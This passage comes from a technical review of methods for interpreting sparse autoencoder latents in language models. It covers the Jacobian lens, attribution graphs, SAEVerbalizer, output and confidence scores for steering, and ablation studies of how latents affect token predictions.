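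### The Jacobian lens

Query Lens needs a separate calculation for each latent. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in July 2026, replaces all the later layers with a single matrix that works for any vector at a given layer. For layer $\ell$, the matrix is

$$\bar J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The average runs over 1,000 prompts, over every position $t$ in a prompt, and over every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. To get a latent's list, we replace $Ud$ with $U\bar J_\ell d$.

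If the Jacobian lens used only $t' = t$, its list would match the one produced by averaging Query Lens scores over the same texts. This is because multiplying a vector by a matrix is linear, so averaging the Jacobians and then applying the result to $d$ gives the same scores as applying each Jacobian to $d$ and averaging the scores.

The choice between them depends partly on compute. Building the matrix for GPT-2 small takes 768 backward passes per text, one for each dimension of the residual stream, while Query Lens takes one pass per latent. Query Lens therefore needs fewer passes for a few latents, but for a dictionary of about 32,000, the matrix needs roughly one-fortieth as many. Ten prompts were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens on Sonnet 4.5, and more prompts improved it only modestly.

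If later positions are included, a token can rank highly because the latent makes the model more likely to write it twenty words later, even if the latent has no effect on the next word. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues wanted this because they were looking for concepts that a model is disposed to put into words at some point. Including later positions also makes their lens a poor guide to the next token, which it predicted worse than the logit lens did through most of Sonnet 4.5's layers.

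Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the Jacobian lens found these concepts more reliably than the other two lenses did. The logit lens found many of the same ones, but mostly in later layers. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens's top tokens in the middle layers include "spider", although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

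### Latents under the Jacobian lens

In an appendix, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues apply the lens to SAE decoder vectors. They measure the excess kurtosis of each latent's scores, which is 0 for a normal distribution. One latent, labeled "numeric constraints and ranges", has an excess kurtosis of 20.9, higher than that of 99.9% of the latents in the dictionary. Its top tokens are "limits", "Limit", "limit" and equivalents in other languages. It is active on phrases like "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", where the model isn't about to write "limit". Checking the list against the next tokens in the latent's activating examples would therefore suggest that the list is wrong, even though it describes the concept well.

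Such latents are a minority. Some latents with high kurtosis promote the next token. A latent counts as one of these if the actual next token is among its top ten tokens more than 10% of the time when it is most active. Excluding these, at most about 15% of latents at any layer passed the kurtosis cut-off.

Most latents in the dictionary get token lists unrelated to their apparent roles. One latent, with a kurtosis of 0.3, is active on the loop variable in code that counts down. Another, with a kurtosis of 0.5, is active on the first digit of a page range in a citation. These latents have clear roles, but no single word describes either one. Adding the indirect effects therefore can't give every latent a readable list, because the list would still consist of tokens.

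The lens is also least useful in roughly the first third of the model, where the plain projection most needs improvement. Its readings there are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues leave open whether the lens fails in these layers or the stream doesn't yet contain anything the model could put into words. Lee and colleagues' low score at layer 7 of Gemma 3 1B, about a quarter of the way through, fits either explanation. The forestry latent is an exception from a much smaller model.

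### What an average Jacobian picks up

The Jacobian lens has attracted criticism for its averaging. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average of many matrices needn't behave like any of them, and show that in four open models it doesn't. To find out what survives the averaging, they factor the length of the lens's output for a unit vector $v$:

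$$\lVert \bar J v \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect that a change along $v$ has on the final stream. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1, with $\rho_\tau$ high if the effect is similar at different distances along the text and $\rho_c$ high if it is similar in different contexts. The lens therefore favours directions with large, consistent effects, and may largely miss a latent whose effect is large but inconsistent.

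In the five-token model, suppose the later blocks turn a latent's decoder vector into $(0, 2, 1)$ on one text and $(0, -2, 1)$ on another. The latent changes the score of "dog" by +4 on the first text and −4 on the second, and changes every other token's score by less. The average vector is $(0, 0, 1)$, which gives "dog" a score of 0 and ranks "the" first with a score of 3, so a reader of the list would have no reason to suspect that the latent affects "dog". Each text's vector has length 2.24 and the average has length 1, so $\rho_c$ is 0.45.

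Effects can also cancel out within a single text. If a latent raises a token's score at even distances and lowers it at odd ones, averaging over positions removes the effect. Ostrow and colleagues propose variants of the lens that pick out such alternating effects, which they tested on small artificial models.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, question how many later positions the lens covers in practice. In Qwen3 8B, they measured how strongly a change at each position affects the final stream at that position and each later one. A small share of the position pairs accounted for most of the total effect. Many of these linked a position to itself or to a close neighbour, and the rest mostly involved a few positions that affect, or respond to, many others. So although the formula gives every later position equal weight, the list mostly reflects the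 next few tokens and a few influential positions.

Yan and colleagues treat the remaining pairs as noise. They rebuilt the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs and counted how often a known intermediate concept appeared in the top ten tokens, across all layers and positions. The average count per prompt rose from 18.7 to 22.1, although it fell slightly on questions that need two steps of reasoning. Keeping only 1% lowered the average to 16.5, so the weaker pairs aren't all noise. They tested the filter on whole activations, and it might work differently for single decoder vectors.

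One proposed explanation for the noise in early layers is that real activations aren't normally distributed and the model isn't linear. If activations were normally distributed, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of the best linear fit from layer $\ell$ to the final stream. In Qwen3 8B, the errors from both sources grow with the number of layers the lens skips.

Ostrow and colleagues reject this approach because activations are known to have extreme outliers, which makes the normal distribution a poor starting point. Yan and colleagues correct for this, so the disagreement is mainly about whether the straight-line fit is a useful way to think about the lens. In both accounts, the lens gives one typical response where the model has many. Its creators chose the average deliberately, to separate what a direction generally makes the model likely to say from how it is used in one context,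 and their results held when they varied the method in several ways. This consistency addresses the concern that the lens depends on arbitrary details, but not the concern about latents whose effects depend on context.

### Following one text, or asking for a description

An attribution graph avoids averaging by describing a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced these graphs in 2025. Instead of carrying a latent's decoder vector all the way to the vocabulary, they link it to the later latents that read it. In simplified form, the strength of the link from latent $i$ to a later latent $j$ is

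$$a_i\,\big(e_j \cdot P d_i\big)$$

where $a_i$ is the first latent's activity, $P$ carries its decoder vector to the second latent's layer with the attention weights held fixed, and $e_j$ is the second latent's encoder vector. Further links run from latents to the logits.

For the "Paris" latent whose main effect is on "France", an attribution graph could include a link to a later "France" latent and another from there to the "France" logit, which would explain why the total effect differs from the direct one. However, the result applies to only one prompt. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues note that attribution graphs can show what caused a particular output, but not what a direction generally makes the model likely to output. The graphs also require dictionaries for the later layers.

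In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a language model to describe the decoder vector in a phrase instead of listing tokens. They give the model a fixed prompt, add the decoder vector to its residual stream at the SAE's layer, and train the later layers to write the latent's description. They take the training descriptions from Neuronpedia and use another language model to filter out vague or poorly supported ones.

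The best version used layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B and 48,000 training examples. On three sets of latents not used in training, its descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52.3%, 80.5% and 56.1% of latents. Without this training, the same model's agreement was 1.2% to 2.5%. Agreement was generally higher in earlier layers. With 12,000 examples, agreement on the first set was 48.1% at layer 16 and 24.5% at layer 53. The vocabulary projection generally works better in later layers, so the two methods could complement each other.

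Neuronpedia's descriptions come from activating examples, though, so the trained model has learned to infer from a decoder vector what kind of text activates the latent. For one latent, Neuronpedia has "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the trained model wrote "forever", the word on which the latent is consistently most active. "Forever" describes the input better, but the training never tests what the latent does to the output. Training has also changed the later layers, so they no longer respond to the decoder vector as the original model's layers did. Meng and colleagues caution that agreement with the references doesn't establish that a description is correct.

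| Method | Needs | Keeps | Drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary projection | The model's weights | The direct effect | All responses of later blocks |
| Tuned lens | A trained map for each layer | The usual relation between whole activations and the final prediction | The response to one latent by itself |
| Query Lens | Sample text and a pass for each latent | The responses of all later blocks to a small change | Later positions and the effects of large changes |
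| Query Lens, single-block version | The same | Each later block's response to the original decoder vector | Paths through two or more blocks |
| Jacobian lens | Sample text and one matrix for each layer | Effects on the next and later tokens that are consistent across texts | Effects that vary with the text or cancel out along it |
| Attribution graph | One prompt and dictionaries for later layers | The later latents through which a latent acts | Changes in attention weights, and every other prompt |
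| SAEVerbalizer | Thousands of labelled latents and further training | Concepts that take more than one token to express | The original later layers, and any test of the effect on the output |

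## Does the list predict what happens when a latent is amplified or removed?

If a token list predicts a latent's effect, amplifying the latent should make its promoted tokens more likely, and removing it should make them less likely. The results so far are mixed. In Liu and Deng's ablations, the first token on a coherent list was clearly tied to the latent's effect, and in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' steering test, descriptions based on token lists usually beat chance. But in the Query Lens tests, the plain projection contained only 6% to 13% of the tokens that amplification promoted most. These averages don't show which lists to trust, so researchers have looked for ways to test individual latents.

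### Input and output scores

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov give each latent two scores. Both use the set $L$ of the 20 tokens with the highest values in the latent's vocabulary projection.

The input score measures whether these tokens match the ones that activate the latent. The researchers take 20 to 100 passages that strongly activate the latent and note the token in each where its activity peaks. If $T$ is the collection of those tokens, the score is the share of them that are in the list:

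$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score measures whether the listed tokens become more likely when the latent is amplified. The model reads the neutral opening "In my experience," once as usual and once with the latent's activity raised by ten times that of the most active latent on the prompt. In each run, let $p$ be the probability of the most likely token in $L$, $r$ its rank in the vocabulary and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. Then

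$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{V}\Big)\,p \qquad\qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

The rank makes almost no difference to the output score. A token with a probability of 1% must be among the 100 most likely, and in Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 that makes the bracket at least 0.9996. The score is therefore practically the gain in probability of the best-placed token on the list, so one token out of 20 is enough for a high score. A low score is ambiguous, because the latent may do nothing or may strongly promote tokens that aren't on its list.

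### Where each score is high

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random residual-stream SAE latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. In the first half of each model, input scores tend to be high and output scores close to zero. The pattern reverses in the last third, and both scores are low in between. Gemma's tied embeddings probably explain much of the pattern in the early layers, since they put the token that activates a latent at the top of its list.

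A latent with a high input score can fail to promote its top tokens when amplified. For one latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B, the top tokens are all spellings of "primary", which is also the word that activates it, so its input score is 0.82. Its output score is 0.000005. When the researchers amplified it strongly after "She saw a", the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The effect makes sense, but the latent promotes the word that follows "primary" and not "primary" itself.

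A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its top tokens are forms of "hair". With a suitable amount of amplification, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess, but with too much it wrote only "hair".

Few latents score high on both measures, and even for those that do, the top tokens can fail to predict the effect of amplification. One in layer 18 has forms of "contact" at the top of its list, an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22. Amplifying it made the model repeat "lenses", which is 18th on the list, too low to appear on a dashboard that shows ten tokens. Amplifying a latent whose top tokens are forms of "mission" made the model write "statement".

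To check whether this was typical, Arad and colleagues measured how often each generated token occurs with the latent's top token in ordinary text, compared with chance. The association was stronger for latents with high input scores, whatever their output scores. It was negative on average for latents with only a high output score, as we would expect if the model simply writes the top token, because words rarely follow themselves. The test used only 100 to 200 token pairs per model.

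### Steering before and after selection

The output score is computed from a single forward pass with the latent amplified, so Arad and colleagues tested whether it predicts what happens over a longer text. They amplified each latent while the model generated up to 20 tokens after each of 50 neutral openings, and counted how many of those tokens were on the latent's list. They tried 12 amplification strengths and chose one for each latent by weighing this count against how unnatural the text was.

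Without selection, the texts contained 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens on average. Keeping only latents with output scores of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while discarding latents at random made no significant difference. Part of the gain came from choosing later layers, where the average was about 0.8 before selection by output score. Selecting by output score within those layers still raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4.

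These results are somewhat circular, because the output score and the measure of success are both based on the same 20 tokens. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test. It starts from a written description of a concept, and a judge model gives the steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low rating on any one pulls it down sharply. The table shows results for two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B.

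| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, as first published by AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE latents with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is true compared with the published AxBench results. Selection improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31 when compared with their own rerun. The selected averages also exclude every concept whose latent failed the cut-off, so they aren't directly comparable with the figures for LoRA and prompting. Still, latents whose lists correctly predict their effect seem easier to steer with, even when the target is a written description.

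The text that activates a latent may predict its steering effect better than Arad and colleagues suggest. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, label latents by matching their activity to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, then discard those with output scores below 0.001. They found that even latents selected using only activating text steered surprisingly well towards their labels.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the logit lens is a strong predictor of where ordinary steering vectors work. But the paper predicts that SAE latents will be most useful where a concept is present in the activations but not aligned with the output. The output score would tend to reject these latents.

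### Selecting by confidence instead

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, propose a way to select latents that doesn't use the token list at all. It measures how much amplifying a latent changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. If $p_{(1)}, \dots, p_{(k)}$ are the $k$ highest probabilities, then

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln p_{(i)} \qquad\qquad \Delta C_k = C_k^{\text{amplified}} - C_k^{\text{normal}}$$

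They use $k = 1$, so only the top token's probability matters. If it rises from 10% to 60%, $\Delta C_1$ is $\ln(0.1/0.6)$, or about −1.8. The top token may differ between runs. The method favours latents with large changes in either direction.

They trained 90 SAEs on middle layers of three models, covering five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they ran the AxBench test on 100 latents, using descriptions written from text that activated each latent.

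| Model | No selection | Output score | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Selecting latents by change in confidence beat the output score by 41%, 37% and 13%. The average, about 30%, is lower than the 52.52% that Wang and colleagues give as their main result. They tried several sets of latents for each SAE, some with only one latent from each end of the ranking, and kept the set that steered best. This probably makes the scores higher than they would be on new concepts.

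A latent can pass this test without promoting any token on its list. So for steering, having a large effect on the output seems to matter more than having a list that describes the effect. The experiment never compares the selected latents' lists with the steered text, so it doesn't show that those lists are inaccurate.

Wang and colleagues also compared steering performance with how well a description of each latent predicts the text that activates it. Across the 90 SAEs, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.30. The correlation between the descriptions' predictive accuracy and the improvement from selection was −0.07, indistinguishable from zero.

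### Removing latents at different depths

Removing a latent disturbs the model less than strongly amplifying it, since the latent is already inactive on most text. Cho and colleagues ablated the Gemma 2 2B latents described earlier, which each point towards a single token, and similar latents from a second kind of SAE and from Gemma 3 1B. The table shows the average change in the logit of each latent's token, which in these models will usually be at or near the top of the latent's list.

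| Model and SAE | First quarter of layers | Last quarter of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | −0.020 | −0.262 |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma Scope | −0.010 | −0.043 |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | −0.070 | −0.229 |

The effect grows with depth in every row, but even the largest average, 0.262, reduces the token's odds against an unaffected token by only 23%. The effect's direction is more reliable than its size. In 178 of 208 tests across five models, removing these latents lowered the token's logit significantly more than removing similarly active latents did. Each test covered one layer of one SAE.

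The size of the effect also depends on the token. Removing a latent for a number lowered that number's logit by 0.52 on average, compared with 0.06 for common nouns.

The choice of SAE matters too. Cho and colleagues compared the token's logit-lens rank at the latent's own layer before and after removing the latent. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rank stayed within twice its original value for 98% of latents, compared with 71% for Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope. They conclude that other latents in Llama's SAEs carry much of the same information. Llama's untied embeddings could also contribute, because the logit lens may rank the token poorly in early layers with or without the latent.

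### The same latent in many contexts

An average over many positions can hide an effect that changes from one text to the next. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measure this variation with a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They remove the same latent in up to 64 contexts where it is active, and record the change in all the logits each time:

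$$\Delta^{(c)} = z^{(c)}_{\text{without}} - z^{(c)}_{\text{with}}$$

In both runs, the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation, so that the only difference is the latent.

Removing a latent always subtracts a multiple of the same decoder vector. If later layers didn't respond and the normalisation scale were fixed, every $\Delta^{(c)}$ would be a negative multiple of the vocabulary projection, and all of them would point in the same direction. To test this, Hoang and colleagues scale each change to length one, call the result $v_c$, and compute the average cosine over all pairs of the $n$ contexts:

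$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{c \neq c'} v_c \cdot v_{c'}$$

A latent needs an average of at least 0.8 to count as having one consistent direction. Otherwise, the method checks whether its effects lie along one line with both signs, form a few separate groups, vary within a few dimensions, or are diffuse.

The experiments use the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and three SAEs with about 65,000 latents each. These are a ReLU SAE, a TopK SAE and a Matryoshka BatchTopK SAE, which learns smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. Hoang and colleagues compare latents tied to stored facts with latents that support operations on whatever is in the prompt.

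The facts are about which country a city is in. The researchers searched for latents that change which country the model places a city in when they are transferred between prompts. For example, transferring them from a prompt about Tokyo to one about Paris should make the model place Paris in Japan, without changing what it represents about the city's language or continent.

For the operations, they used four tasks:

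- copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a random sequence
- giving the label that the prompt has assigned to certain words
- completing made-up rules, such as "every storpist is a stopin"
- translating a word after a few examples, which also requires stored vocabulary

They kept latents that were active at the last position in at least 90% of a task's examples. These latents matter for the tasks. For instance, removing the nine TopK latents for the labelling task cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine other, similarly active latents left it at 94% on average.

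The table gives the share of latents in each class. It leaves out fact latents with too few usable contexts, which make up 45% of those selected. The last column combines the three SAEs and counts a latent once for each task it appears in.

| Effects across contexts | Facts, ReLU | Facts, TopK | Facts, Matryoshka | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
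| One line with both signs, or a few separate groups | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Within a few dimensions | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% | 1.3% |
| Diffuse or unresolved | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| No class fits | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% | 66.5% |
| Number of latents | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 | 239 |

Only 25 of 10,632 fact latents and 3 of 239 operation latents have effects in a consistent direction. However, about a fifth of the fact latents have effects confined to a few dimensions, compared with about one in 80 of the operation latents. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a "France" latent might favour another country in one sentence and shift the language in another. If so, a few token lists might describe such a latent reasonably well, but a single list would not.

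A latent can fail the test for a consistent direction and still have a useful list, because the test is strict. It compares the logits of all 256,000 tokens, so two effects could share their top ten tokens and still have a low cosine similarity because of many small differences elsewhere. It also weights every context equally, even those where removing the latent changes almost nothing. Layer 12 is only halfway through the model, and latents near the output would probably be more consistent.

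*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to predict which latents have stable effects, along with unwanted changes in other latents, from properties that can be measured without intervening. One of these properties, the latent's direct effect on the logits, was the best predictor of unwanted changes in Pythia 70M. The best predictor was the crowding of decoder vectors in GPT-2 small and the geometry of the encoder vectors in Gemma 2 2B.

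### Why a copying latent has no single correct list

Suppose a latent helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt. It has to raise the logit of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Its vocabulary projection is the same in both, so the difference has to come from how the later blocks respond. For example, the latent might cause a later attention head to copy the word from its earlier position, so the decoder vector doesn't need to contain any information about the word.

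A list that puts "apple" first would be wrong whenever the copied word is "car". Averaging over contexts doesn't help. If the latent raises the copied word's logit by 5, and the prompts copy 1,000 different words equally often, the average gain for each word is 0.005, so an averaged list would mostly show minor effects that the contexts have in common. The correct description is a rule, such as "promotes the word that followed the current word last time".

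Hoang and colleagues removed all the latents for each task together and then measured accuracy, so they haven't shown that any particular latent does the copying. But the diffuse effects they found are what we should expect from latents with this role.

### Three reasons for a failed prediction

A list can fail to predict the result of an intervention because it leaves out an indirect effect, because the latent's effect varies with context, or because the experimenter has amplified the latent beyond its normal range. The "primary" latent seems to have an indirect effect that its list leaves out, and a copying latent has an effect that varies with context.

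Amplification beyond the normal range is harder to recognise, because it can make a list look right as well as wrong. With moderate over-amplification, later blocks receive inputs unlike anything in training, and their responses may have little to do with the latent's usual role. With extreme amplification, the list eventually comes true. In a model with RMSNorm, each block normalises its input, which limits how large its output can get. The latent's own contribution $a\,d$ has no such limit. As $a$ grows, the final stream therefore points more and more along $d$, and the logits approach

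$$\frac{\sqrt{n}}{\lVert d \rVert}\, W_U(\gamma \odot d)$$

where $n$ is now the number of dimensions in the stream. This is the vocabulary projection multiplied by a constant. If we amplify a latent enough, the top of its list becomes the model's prediction, whatever the latent does at normal strength. This may be part of the reason why the over-amplified "hair" latent produced nothing but "hair". It also means that a high output score, which comes from strong amplification, is weaker evidence about normal activity than it appears to be.

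Smaller steps avoid this problem. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) steers by a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction, and treats steps scaled by a latent's maximum activation separately. An attribution score predicted the effects of the small steps. A statistical coefficient used to select latents did much worse. It was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the actual effect, and had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of the pairs tested, depending on the setting.

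A researcher could distinguish the three reasons by taking, say, 50 texts on which the latent is naturally active and setting its activity in each to four values: slightly below its natural value, slightly above it, the highest value it reaches in ordinary text, and ten times that highest value. The researcher would record how the logits change, then repeat the two small changes with the outputs of all later blocks frozen at their normal values to isolate the direct effect.

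| Result | Reason the list failed |
|---|---|
| Small steps promote the same tokens in every text, but not the listed ones. Freezing the later blocks brings the listed tokens back. | Missing indirect effect |
| Small steps promote different tokens in different texts. | Effect that varies with context |
| Small steps promote the listed tokens in every text, but large steps promote others. | Amplification beyond the normal range |

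More than one reason can apply to the same latent. If slightly amplifying the "primary" latent raises "school" in most texts, then its list failed because it leaves out an indirect effect. If "school" rises only under strong amplification, the result may be weak evidence of what the latent normally does. Existing studies each cover part of this design. Hoang and colleagues vary the context but only remove latents. Arad and colleagues vary the strength, but they use neutral openings, on which most latents would normally be inactive.
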